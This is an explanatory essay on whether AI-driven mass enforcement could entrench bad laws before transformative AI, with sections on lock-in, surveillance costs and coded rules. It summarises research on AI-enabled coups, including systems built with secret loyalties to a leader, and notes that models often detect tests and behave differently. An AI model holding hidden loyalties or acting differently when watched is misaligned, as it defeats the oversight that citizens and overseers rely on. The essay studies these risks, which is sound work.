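# Does AI-enabled mass enforcement remove the chance to correct mistakes before transformative AI arrives?

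## What exactly is the worry?

No government punishes everyone who breaks its laws. Police forces are small, courts are slow, and officials often decide that a rule is not worth enforcing. Artificial intelligence eases the limits on staff and time because software can now watch camera footage, read messages and send out fines, work that used to need a person at each step. Some legal scholars and technologists think incomplete enforcement was useful because it let people live in ways the law forbade, and some of those people later persuaded others that the law was wrong. Others, who study the very long run, think that much more powerful AI could preserve whatever laws and rulers are in place when it arrives. The worry is that AI enforcement could hold today's mistakes in place for years or decades, and that more powerful AI could then make them permanent.

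American sodomy laws are the usual example. In 1986, when the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's, 25 states had one. In July of that year, Gallup found that 32% of Americans thought gay relations between consenting adults should be legal and 57% thought they should be illegal (*LGBTQ+ Rights*). By May 2021, 79% thought they should be legal. Attitudes have cooled a little since. On the separate question of whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, 62% said yes in May 2026, the lowest share since 2016 (Gallup 2026).

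States that kept sodomy laws rarely enforced them against consenting adults in private. The Supreme Court noted this pattern in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), when it struck down the laws in the 13 states that still had them. The two men in that case were prosecuted only because Houston police entered the home in response to a report about weapons and found them having sex. A Texas court fined each man $200.

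In Minnesota, sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001, and same-sex marriage became legal in 2013. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of privacy software, considers what would have happened if, since the state's founding in the 1850s, every offender had known that police would identify and jail them at once. Hardly anyone in Minnesota would have lived in a same-sex couple or known one, and Marlinspike doubts that the state would ever have voted for same-sex marriage. On this view, free debate would not have been enough, because people learn what they want largely from what they have seen and done, and hearing an alternative described is a poor substitute.

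In 2013 the tools for this were mostly phone location records and licence-plate scanners. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney updated the argument in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). They write that AI can now analyse the contents of communications and answer complicated questions about where someone has been, which until recently took human analysts. They expect something like a speed camera for any rule a government wants to enforce, with immediate fines. They also describe how same-sex relationships and marijuana went from immoral and illegal, to moral but still illegal, to moral and legal. Near-total enforcement would remove the middle stage.

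### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this.

1. AI lowers the cost of detecting and punishing violations so far that governments can enforce many rules against most of the people who break them.
2. Societies correct their mistakes partly through enforcement gaps, meaning the share of violations that go undetected or unpunished, whether because officials lack the means or because they choose not to act.
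3. When those gaps close, laws become harder to change and rulers harder to remove.
4. That difficulty lasts until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
5. Transformative AI then lets whoever holds power make the existing arrangement permanent.

The conclusion is that societies would carry their present mistakes into a period when they can no longer undo them.

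Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Researchers can compare the price of a camera network with the wages of the officers it replaces, trace how particular laws were repealed or struck down, and study what happened to dissent in places that already run such systems. Premise 3 is the hardest to test because no state yet enforces its whole legal code by machine, so researchers have to extrapolate a long way from findings about traffic fines or censorship.

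Premises 4 and 5 are forecasts. Premise 4 compares two dates that nobody knows, when the entrenchment ends and when transformative AI arrives. Premise 5 combines a claim about what future technology could do with a claim about what its owners would choose to do with it, and the first could be true even if the second is false. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most careful work on the subject, but it is almost entirely about what would be feasible, with little on how likely anyone is to do it.

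All five premises have to hold for the conclusion to follow. If, for illustration, each had a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. Without premises 4 and 5, the argument is a complaint about civil liberties, perhaps a serious one, concerning damage that later generations can repair. If premises 2 and 3 are dropped instead, transformative AI might still lock in bad institutions, but mass enforcement would no longer be the reason they were bad.

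### What the terms mean

Course correction is a society's ability to notice that a law, policy or ruler is a mistake and to change it without intolerable harm. A society lacks this ability if everyone privately knows that a law is wrong but nobody dares to say so, and so the law doesn't change. It also lacks this ability if it can remove a ruler only by civil war, because few people would call that much harm tolerable.

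Legal scholars have mostly discussed an extreme case, perfect enforcement, in which the authorities detect and punish every violation or make violations impossible. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, listed early signs of it, including red-light cameras and the web crawlers that the recording industry used to look for pirated music. Fallon (2024), in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, argues that the US constitution, as courts now interpret it, would not prevent it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but on Fallon's reading it gives no protection against technology that reveals only illegal conduct.

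Punishing a violation is different from making it impossible. Stanford CIS (2010), in a discussion of the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's work, illustrates the difference with a traffic-light camera and a speed bump. The camera makes punishment more likely, but a driver can still decide to run the light and then contest the fine in court. The speed bump leaves the driver little to decide and nobody to argue with. Software contains many restrictions that work like the speed bump. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, gives the example of drones whose software prevents them from flying near an airport.

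The worry is about pervasive enforcement, which means detecting and penalizing most violations of a rule across a whole population, largely by automatic means. It does not depend on perfect enforcement, which may never exist. The definition applies to each rule separately, so a country with a speed camera on every road would have pervasive enforcement of its speed limits even if it did little to enforce its other laws.

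A government could also detect nearly every violation but punish very selectively, which is a different worry from pervasive enforcement. Marlinspike cites an estimate that US federal criminal law fills about 27,000 pages, so that almost everyone has broken some part of it. A government that could see every violation could then punish anyone it chose and leave its friends alone. The enforcement gap would stay wide on average, but it would no longer protect the people who most needed it.

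Premises 3 and 4 describe entrenchment, a lasting but not permanent increase in how hard it is to change an institution or remove its rulers. Premise 5 is about lock-in, which is a much bigger claim. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then, and only a much smaller range of outcomes remains at all likely afterward. Human extinction is one of their examples. By "long run" they mean a very long time, since they count a lock-in of values as global if it lasts for millions of years, even when something eventually ends it.

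The definition concerns probabilities, so it has no sharp threshold, and reasonable people can disagree about how much narrowing is enough. It also leaves open whether anyone would be able to change things. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rejected that wording because it raises the question of who would be doing the changing. William MacAskill makes the same point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he regards people in power who could change their society but never do as one of the central cases. He also argues that rulers could use a short period of entrenchment to secure a longer one, then use that to secure one longer still, which he calls lock-in escape velocity.

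The term transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who hear the definition picture something far too small, on the scale of what business writers call a fourth industrial revolution. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In those charts, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death or the two world wars produced.

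Writing on lock-in usually refers instead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. AI might well transform society before it reached that standard. This matters for premise 5 because the methods they describe for making an institution last rely on machines being able to do all the work of running and defending it. They add, however, that AI well short of human ability in some areas could be enough.

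### How strong is the claim?

People who share this worry do not all claim the same amount, and much of the disagreement about it comes from sliding between versions.

The mildest version of the worry is that correction becomes slower. Custers argues that perfect enforcement by technology "impedes" the development of legal systems, because officials miss the signals that a rule has stopped being fair. Elections, courts and parliaments continue to operate, but with less information about which rules need to change. Custers says explicitly that strong enforcement is not bad in itself. In Minnesota's case, the sodomy laws might have ended in 2041, for example, instead of 2001. Such a delay leads to lock-in only if transformative AI arrives during the extra forty years.

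A stronger version of the worry is that correction comes to depend on the rulers' consent. Bad laws can still be repealed, possibly overnight, but only if the rulers want it, and nobody else can make them want it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe such an institution as stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. They think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change apart from a few endorsed ones, such as democratic votes, so how bad this is depends on who decides. If it is a ruling family or a party committee, Minnesota's couples have to wait for people who have probably never met them to change their minds.

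The strongest version of the worry is that correction becomes impossible. In this version, nobody in Minnesota, including its rulers, ever has the experience that would make them want a different law. Schneier and Penney come close to this view when they write that "social progress becomes impossible" to the extent that AI surveillance chills experimentation in public or in private. Fallon leans the same way, holding that moral, political and legal evolution requires some lawbreaking.

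These versions place very different demands on the five premises. If correction were truly impossible, premise 4 would need no separate defence, since nothing could end the entrenchment before transformative AI came. But premise 3 would then be a very strong claim, and a single law repealed under heavy surveillance would count against it. If correction is only slower, the claim is much easier to believe, but premise 4 needs much more support. If correction depends on the rulers' consent, the demands on both premises fall between these two cases. This version fits premise 5 best, because rulers who can already block every change they dislike are the people most able to use powerful AI to keep things that way.

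### Does the worry count against monitoring AI?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as multiplications. Compute monitoring means tracking who holds AI chips and what large computations they run on them. Capability monitoring means testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and watching how people use the models.

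Both are enforcement, or at least the detection part of it. A rule against building a certain kind of model does little unless somebody can find out who is breaking it, and for the most dangerous models the aim would be to catch almost every violation. So a person who accepts the five premises seems to have a reason to oppose such monitoring, or at least to be wary of it. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help rulers reduce the risk from widely accessible bioweapons, and that the same surveillance would help keep them in power.

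There is also a case for the opposite conclusion. A society that cannot see who is building what may lose its chance of course correction even without mass enforcement, if a small group could use transformative AI to lock in its own values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming locked in later. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI announced in April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock recommend reporting rules for AI companies and testing of advanced models before release. Their stated purpose is to keep governments' options open while nobody knows which rules will be needed.

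Monitoring of this kind might therefore be an example of the danger, a precaution against it, or too narrow for the worry to apply much. A register of a few thousand data centres is much narrower than a camera on every street. The difference shrinks if dangerous models come to run on ordinary computers, or if the officials who keep the register find other uses for it.

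## How does AI make enforcement cheaper and less dependent on people?

The first premise is that AI makes enforcement cheaper. Before a government can punish someone for breaking a rule, it has to notice the act, identify who did it, link that person to its other information about them, and decide that the act broke the rule. Then it has to impose a penalty and deal with any objection. AI has made some of these steps almost free but hardly changed others, and the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process.

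### From the camera to the appeal

Machines did much of the sensing before AI arrived, but the expensive part was watching what they recorded. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes a protest march that a police drone films from above while traffic cameras and licence-plate readers record the route. Software can go through hours of such footage in minutes, so police can pick out a marcher long after the march. People still decide where the cameras go, install them and repair them.

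Identification is also largely automatic. Face recognition software compares each passing face with the photographs on a watchlist, and plate readers check number plates against a list of vehicles. British police forces still have an officer compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph before anyone stops the person.

Linking that person to other records used to take an investigator days or weeks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but he writes that powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. People still have to approve access, since agencies must agree to share their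 files and sometimes need permission from a court or legislature. Someone also has to resolve cases such as two men sharing a name and birthday.

To decide whether an act broke a rule, software first needs the rule in a form it can read, and converting laws into that form has become very cheap. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) collected the local law codes of 9,239 American cities and counties, about 7 million pages, and converted them to clean text for roughly $0.30 per 1,000 pages, or about $2,100 for nearly all the local law that American governments publish. Interpreting the text was harder. A small AI model sorted the passages into categories such as rules, enforcement powers and procedures. When a stronger model rechecked the 5.5% of labels that looked most difficult, its labels matched only about 60% of them. Many of these laws also leave the decision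 to an official. Under one passage in the collection, a code enforcement officer "may" issue notices and citations, so a programmer has to specify when the software would issue them.

Penalties vary more than any other step in how much they depend on people. Software can send a fine, suspend a licence or stop a benefit payment with nobody involved, but arrests and prisons still need staff. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents, meaning programs that pursue goals with little supervision, to watch street cameras and issue traffic citations if governments authorise them to. Detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose new software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors visited and confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up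 late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for handling the flags.

Appeals are the part of enforcement that depends most on people. Some US judges use AI for research and drafting, as Kolt notes, but a person still signs the decision. Suppose a city goes from 10,000 tickets a year to a million, and one recipient in fifty contests the ticket. The city then has to hold 20,000 hearings instead of 200. It can hire more judges, automate the hearings or make it harder to object, but only hiring judges keeps people in the process at the old rate. Kolt also worries that people who want to challenge a law may be punished under it before a court has heard them.

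### Why governments never caught everyone

Kolt attributes partial enforcement to the limited capacity of human organisations and cites two classic economics papers, Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) and George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). In Becker's model, a would-be offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If speeding is worth $20 to a driver and the fine is $200, police deter that driver once they catch more than one speeder in ten. If the fine is $2,000, they need to catch only slightly more than one in a hundred, which takes far fewer police.

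Governments can substitute harsher penalties for detection only up to a point, because worse crimes need harsher penalties. If the law hangs people for petty theft, a thief risks nothing extra by killing the witness. So governments still have to pay for some detection. Stigler concluded that a society should buy only as much compliance as it thinks it can afford, which means it should stop adding enforcement when another dollar spent on catching people would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

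Cheaper detection moves that stopping point toward catching everyone. It also allows milder penalties than occasional enforcement requires, since a fine just above $20 would deter the same driver if every speeder paid it. Legislatures don't have to reduce the fines, though, and they set many of today's penalties when they expected few offenders to pay them. Stigler's reasoning also explains only one part of the enforcement gap. Officials who don't enforce a law because they think it foolish can keep ignoring it however cheap the cameras get.

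East Germany shows how many people a state needed when it relied on them to watch its population. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in a population of 16.4 million, or one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants.

Even so, the Stasi could listen to only a small fraction of what people said. One study of university students found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day, which takes a little under two hours to hear at normal speed. If East Germans spoke as much, a listener on an eight-hour shift could cover four or five people. All 91,000 Stasi employees, doing nothing but listening every day, would have covered about 410,000 people, or 2.5% of the population. Covering everyone would have taken about 3.6 million listeners.

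A language model could read the transcripts instead. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the 16,000 words a person says each day come to about 21,000 tokens. At 20 cents per million tokens, roughly the price of cheap commercial models since 2024, reading everything one person says would cost about $1.56 a year. Doing this for all of East Germany would cost about $26 million a year, while paying 91,000 people $50,000 each would cost about $4.6 billion.

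This comparison makes automated listening look better than it is. It leaves out the cost of microphones, transcription and storage, and a cheap model will misread jokes and slang. Stasi officers also recruited informants, intimidated people and arrested them, which a language model does not do. But even if automated listening cost twenty times as much, it would still cost about a ninth of the payroll, and it would cover everyone instead of one person in forty. The comparison does not show whether police forces that buy such software then employ fewer officers, but economists have studied this in China.

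### How much do false alarms matter?

Suppose police scan 100,000 faces in a crowd that includes 10 wanted people. The software recognises 90% of the wanted people and raises one false alert for every 6,000 other faces. It will produce 9 correct alerts and about 17 false ones. Two thirds of the alerts are wrong despite the low error rate, because almost everyone in the crowd is innocent. If each alert automatically led to a fine, about 17 of the 26 people fined would have done nothing wrong.

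These rates are close to what Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured in 2023 when it tested the London police's system with a watchlist of 10,000 people and a fairly permissive setting. The Metropolitan Police reported a much lower rate of false alerts on the streets, with ten from about three million faces in the year to September 2025, or one in 300,000. At that rate, the same crowd would produce a false alert about one time in three. The street figures don't measure how many wanted people the cameras missed, and a stricter setting usually misses more of them.

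False alerts become numerous again at larger scale. If 60 million people each pass ten cameras a day, London's error rate produces 2,000 false alerts a day and the laboratory's produces 100,000. That many errors rule out automatic punishment for rare offences, but they do little to prevent mass surveillance. When software narrows 100,000 comparisons to 26, an officer can check those pairs of photographs in a few minutes. The checking needs only a small staff, who may start approving every alert after seeing enough correct ones.

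When an offence is common, a much smaller share of the accusations are wrong. If 20,000 of 100,000 drivers are speeding, a camera with the same two error rates will issue 18,000 correct tickets and about 13 wrong ones. A government could send them all out without human review and correct the few mistakes on appeal. So the rules that are easiest to enforce without people are the ones broken most often, and those are often the rules where the enforcement gap has been widest.

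### Who writes the rule that the machine enforces?

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested whether a speed limit needs interpretation, even though a car is either above it or not. They recorded a car's speed throughout a commute of about an hour and gave the data, with the speed limits along the route, to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to issue tickets for that drive. Some had instructions to follow the letter of the law, some its intent, and some received a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed.

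The results ranged from no tickets at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A car that stays slightly over the limit for ten minutes has committed one violation or several hundred, depending on how the programmer counts. Traffic law never needed a rule for this because a police officer writes only one ticket. Programmers with the reviewed specification still disagreed, but much less, so most of the variation came from choices that nobody had made in advance. A government could avoid most of it by making those choices carefully, though this would amount to making law.

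A much longer test took place recently in baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box over home plate. Major League Baseball (MLB) has tried to automate this call with cameras. For *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven MLB executives, attended games and traced the versions the league had tried since 2019. The league took seven years to settle on a system, and the strike zone in the software differs from the one in the rulebook.

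| | Written rule | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A box over the whole plate | A flat plane at the middle of the plate |

The league used height because the cameras could not track a batter's stance reliably. It chose the percentages partly to produce more action for spectators. It adopted the flat plane because curveballs drop sharply and can clip the edge of the box. Such a pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires almost never call it one, and they told the league that players would stop trusting a machine that called it a strike.

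The league also decided how often to use the machine. In the 2026 season, a human umpire calls every pitch, and a team can have the machine review calls until it has lost two appeals. In a 2024 league survey, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans wanted the machine to make every call.

Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is the rule, because people live under the coded version. They mention speed cameras that fine drivers only when they exceed the posted limit by several miles per hour, which suggests that automated enforcement need not be to the letter. Whoever sets the parameters can write the old tolerance into the software and later adjust it without amending the rule. But the league spent seven years consulting players who could complain loudly and fans who could stop watching. People who receive benefit payments or live under a curfew seldom have that kind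 of influence, and someone could quietly remove the tolerance.

### What happens when no one can refuse?

People who enforce rules sometimes decline to, as when a clerk loses a form, a police officer looks away or a regiment stays in its barracks. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German authorities had thousands of police, soldiers and militia ready to stop them. Some militia members had refused to report for duty. The local commanders had no clear order from Berlin and held the rest back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government had extensive Stasi files, but it still needed people willing to act on them.

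In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute part of the difference to soldiers and police changing sides, which is more likely when the crowd is peaceful and might include their relatives. It is hard to tell whether these defections cause a campaign to succeed, since soldiers also desert a government that already looks beaten. When only a few people refuse orders, they can fail to stop a crackdown. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and sent the troops in, and he went to prison for five years.

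*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds on this history. Anyone who wanted to seize or keep power illegally has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that obey only the leader, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an extreme case, in which institutions are run entirely by AGI.

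The argument is about coups, but it also applies to ordinary enforcement, possibly sooner. A coup needs AI that can replace armed force, which is still mostly beyond current systems. Amodei, whose company sells AI to the military, writes that today's best models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose their own targets. Reading messages, matching records and sending fines don't require robots, so clerks may lose the power to refuse well before soldiers do.

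AI agents can also refuse orders if someone has trained them to, but they are more likely than human officers to all act the same way. Thousands of officers each make their own decision, and a government can usually find some who will obey. Kolt notes that AI agents will probably run on a handful of underlying models, so their behaviour will be closely correlated. If a model refuses an order, every copy may refuse it, and if the model complies, probably every copy will.

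*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI that obeys the law even when its user gives an illegal order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to require such AI for military and official use. Kolt reports that in some tests, an explicit instruction to follow the law is enough to improve compliance. However, models often detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so good results may not carry over to real use. AI systems may also come to draft and interpret the laws they are supposed to obey.

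Law-following AI could stop a general from arresting the legislature, but it would not protect people from a bad law that is valid, which is a larger gap for course correction. A law-following police system in Georgia in 1986 would have enforced the sodomy law against couples whom human officers mostly left alone, unless someone had built in the same discretion.

The other proposal is for the companies that supply AI to limit what governments may do with it. These limits can cover lawful uses as well as illegal ones. The proposal also gives private companies a say in which laws get enforced, and Kolt warns that companies might use that power to serve their business interests.

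### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

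The reason Amodei gave in his statement that day is directly relevant to law-following AI. He argued that mass domestic surveillance, where it is legal, is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. A promise to stay within the law would therefore have allowed the department to combine purchased records on Americans, which Anthropic wanted to prevent.

The department had another supplier within two days. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, and the two sides changed it after a public backlash. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the wording added on 2 March bars domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at the time that nobody had formally signed the new language, and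 outside readers disagreed about how much it would prevent. Still, Anthropic's refusal and the attention it drew may have helped get a limit into a rival's contract.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

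Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and the courts reached opposite decisions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

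Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The court's majority took these refusals as evidence that the department could not depend on Claude, and raised the prospect of a model shutting down in the middle of a military operation. The judges held that weighing the risks was up to the president and the secretary. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, which denied that the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

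So Anthropic could withhold its own product, but it could not stop the department from buying a similar one, and it suffered serious consequences for trying. Its position was more like Xu Qinxian's than that of the forces in Leipzig, because one refusal mattered little while others were willing to do the job. Several suppliers insisting on the same terms would be harder to replace, but even they would have no leverage over a government that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

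The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

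## Which ways of correcting a bad law depend on gaps in enforcement?

People who want to change a law can vote, sue, publish, march, leave, or break it openly or quietly. Only quiet rule-breaking, the subject of Marlinspike's essay, always depends on the authorities missing or tolerating violations. The others can work against a strictly enforced law, although surveillance can weaken each of them in other ways.

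| Route | Does it need a gap in enforcing the bad law? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | No | A secret ballot, and voters who know what the alternative is like |
| Courts | No, and usually the police must catch someone | Violations that are still possible, and independent judges |
| Press | No | Sources whom officials cannot identify at once |
| Lawful protest | No | Enough people willing to show their faces |
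| Civil disobedience | No, because protesters want attention | Penalties that people can bear, and time to organise |
| Quiet rule-breaking | Yes | Neighbours who eventually find out and see no harm |
| Emigration | Only if leaving is illegal | Somewhere with a different law |

Press reporting and emigration can help correct a bad law, but they often depend on a gap in enforcing some other law. In 2013, newspapers revealed PRISM, a secret US programme that collected data from internet companies. They knew about it because Edward Snowden, a contractor, had illegally copied classified files and reached Hong Kong before anyone stopped him. East Germans could leave in large numbers in 1989 only once Hungary stopped turning them back at its border with Austria.

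### Test cases need arrests

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) lists three laws that the US Supreme Court struck down after people arrested under them challenged their convictions: Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, Texas's ban on flag burning and Texas's sodomy law.

An enforcement gap can even hinder a lawsuit. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 and hardly ever enforced the ban. When a doctor and several patients challenged it, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1961, largely because the state was not prosecuting anyone. Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, the police arrested them within days, and a court fined them $100 each. They appealed, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1965. Texas's highest civil court likewise refused to rule on the state's sodomy law in 1994, partly because nobody was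 facing prosecution under it, and the law stood for another nine years.

Courts may correct bad laws quite well under a system that detects every offence and then holds trials, but they do badly under one that makes the offence impossible. Rich points out that such a system produces no defendant and no public trial at which anyone could argue that the law is unjust. People may not notice that they have lost an option, or may not know that the government removed it. Stanford CIS explains that Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, worried that if devices stay connected to their makers, a court order could eliminate a forbidden practice everywhere at once. Custers adds that people restricted by software often can't tell whom to sue.

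Near-certain punishment could have the same effect as prevention if the penalty were so heavy that nobody volunteered to be the test case. However, some courts will hear a challenge before any arrest. In 2001, a Minnesota court struck down the state's sodomy law in a suit brought by people who were not being prosecuted. Plaintiffs in such cases usually have to show a real threat of prosecution, which would be easier under pervasive enforcement.

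Juries can also create a gap in enforcement by refusing to convict. Before the Civil War, Northern juries often refused to convict people who had helped runaway slaves, and juries during Prohibition did the same for alcohol offences. Automatic fines would keep most such cases from reaching a jury.

People who practise civil disobedience usually expect the police to come, though Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would crush it. Rich notes that breaking the law can be a critical part of the message, as when opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that anyone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty.

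The 1963 Birmingham campaign relied on the limited number of people the police could jail. They arrested more than 2,000 people in about a week that May, many of them children, and ran out of room in the jails. If the city could have taken $500 from each marcher's bank account instead, it could have punished everyone without any arrests for the press to photograph.

Organisers also need to plan in private. Kolt's example of AI agents policing online conversation would catch a campaign while organisers were still planning it. In 1956 Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the group could keep the names secret. Police with phone location records could now work out much of such a list without asking the group for it.

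### How the sodomy and marijuana laws fell

In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Marlinspike accepts that the bills on same-sex marriage and marijuana passed by ordinary democratic means, but doubts they would have passed if nobody had been able to break the law first. Schneier quoted that passage at length in a blog post, *The Value of Breaking the Law*, before writing *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* with Penney, so that essay and Marlinspike's should not count as independent support. Neither examines in detail how the reforms came about.

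Many states dropped their sodomy laws with little public argument. In 1955 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, decided to leave private sex between consenting adults out of the model criminal code it was drafting. Illinois adopted the idea in 1961. By 1986 about half the states had ended their sodomy laws, most of them as one item in a long new criminal code, even though Gallup still found a majority of the public against legal gay relations. So legislatures could correct these laws before most voters thought they were wrong.

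The institute's experts drew on evidence of undetected lawbreaking. Alfred Kinsey's team had interviewed thousands of American men about their sex lives, and in 1948 Kinsey reported that 37% had had at least one homosexual experience to orgasm since adolescence. Later researchers criticised his sample for including too many prisoners and volunteers. Still, if the police had caught every offender, far fewer men would have had such experiences to report.

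Same-sex marriage depended more on public opinion. Minnesota's voters rejected a constitutional ban on it in November 2012 after a large campaign, and the legislature legalised it the following May. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 14% of Americans said they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage. About a third of them said this was because they knew someone gay, which was the most common reason given. People's explanations for changing their minds are not very reliable, but knowing someone gay is the mechanism that Marlinspike describes.

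By then, however, Minnesotans no longer had to break the law to provide the example. Same-sex relationships had been legal in the state for eleven years when it voted, and couples in Massachusetts had been marrying since 2004. Minnesotans could have learned something from Massachusetts even if their own state had enforced its laws perfectly. Differences in law between places can partly substitute for gaps in enforcement within one place, so strict enforcement would be more worrying if every state and country had the same laws.

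Marijuana fits Marlinspike's account better. In 1969, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they had tried it, and 12% wanted it legal. By 2013 the figures were 38% and 58%. Some of that correlation arises because people who approve of marijuana are more willing to try it and to admit it. But widespread use also let a large share of voters judge official warnings from experience. In 2012, when Colorado and Washington voted to legalise it, about 31.5 million Americans had used marijuana in the past year and police made about 658,000 arrests for possession, so a user's risk of arrest was roughly one in fifty a year.

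The two states also needed a gap in federal enforcement after their voters legalized marijuana, because it remained illegal under federal law. In August 2013 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to focus on matters such as sales to minors and trafficking by gangs, and to leave state-regulated shops mostly alone. If software had enforced federal law automatically, no marijuana shops would have opened in Colorado despite the new state law.

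Open campaigning was also essential, and campaigners could cite the arrests as evidence. In 2013 the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Black Americans were nearly four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession, although the two groups used the drug at similar rates. In both histories, quiet rule-breaking seems to have produced much of the evidence and many of the supporters for reform, but other people got the law changed.

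Custers compares legal change to evolution, with rule-breaking as the mutation and courts and legislatures as the selection. Most mutations are useless or harmful, as he acknowledges, and a rule that survives is not necessarily better. Some unpunished lawbreaking also made bad laws harder to correct. Between 1877 and 1950, white mobs lynched more than 4,000 Black Americans, and local officials rarely prosecuted anyone for it.

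### Does surveillance make people more cautious?

Schneier and Penney expect AI surveillance to make people conform. They say the effect grows as governments combine surveillance with personalised warnings, uncertainty and authority. Their essay contains no measurements, but Penney had published measurements ten years earlier.

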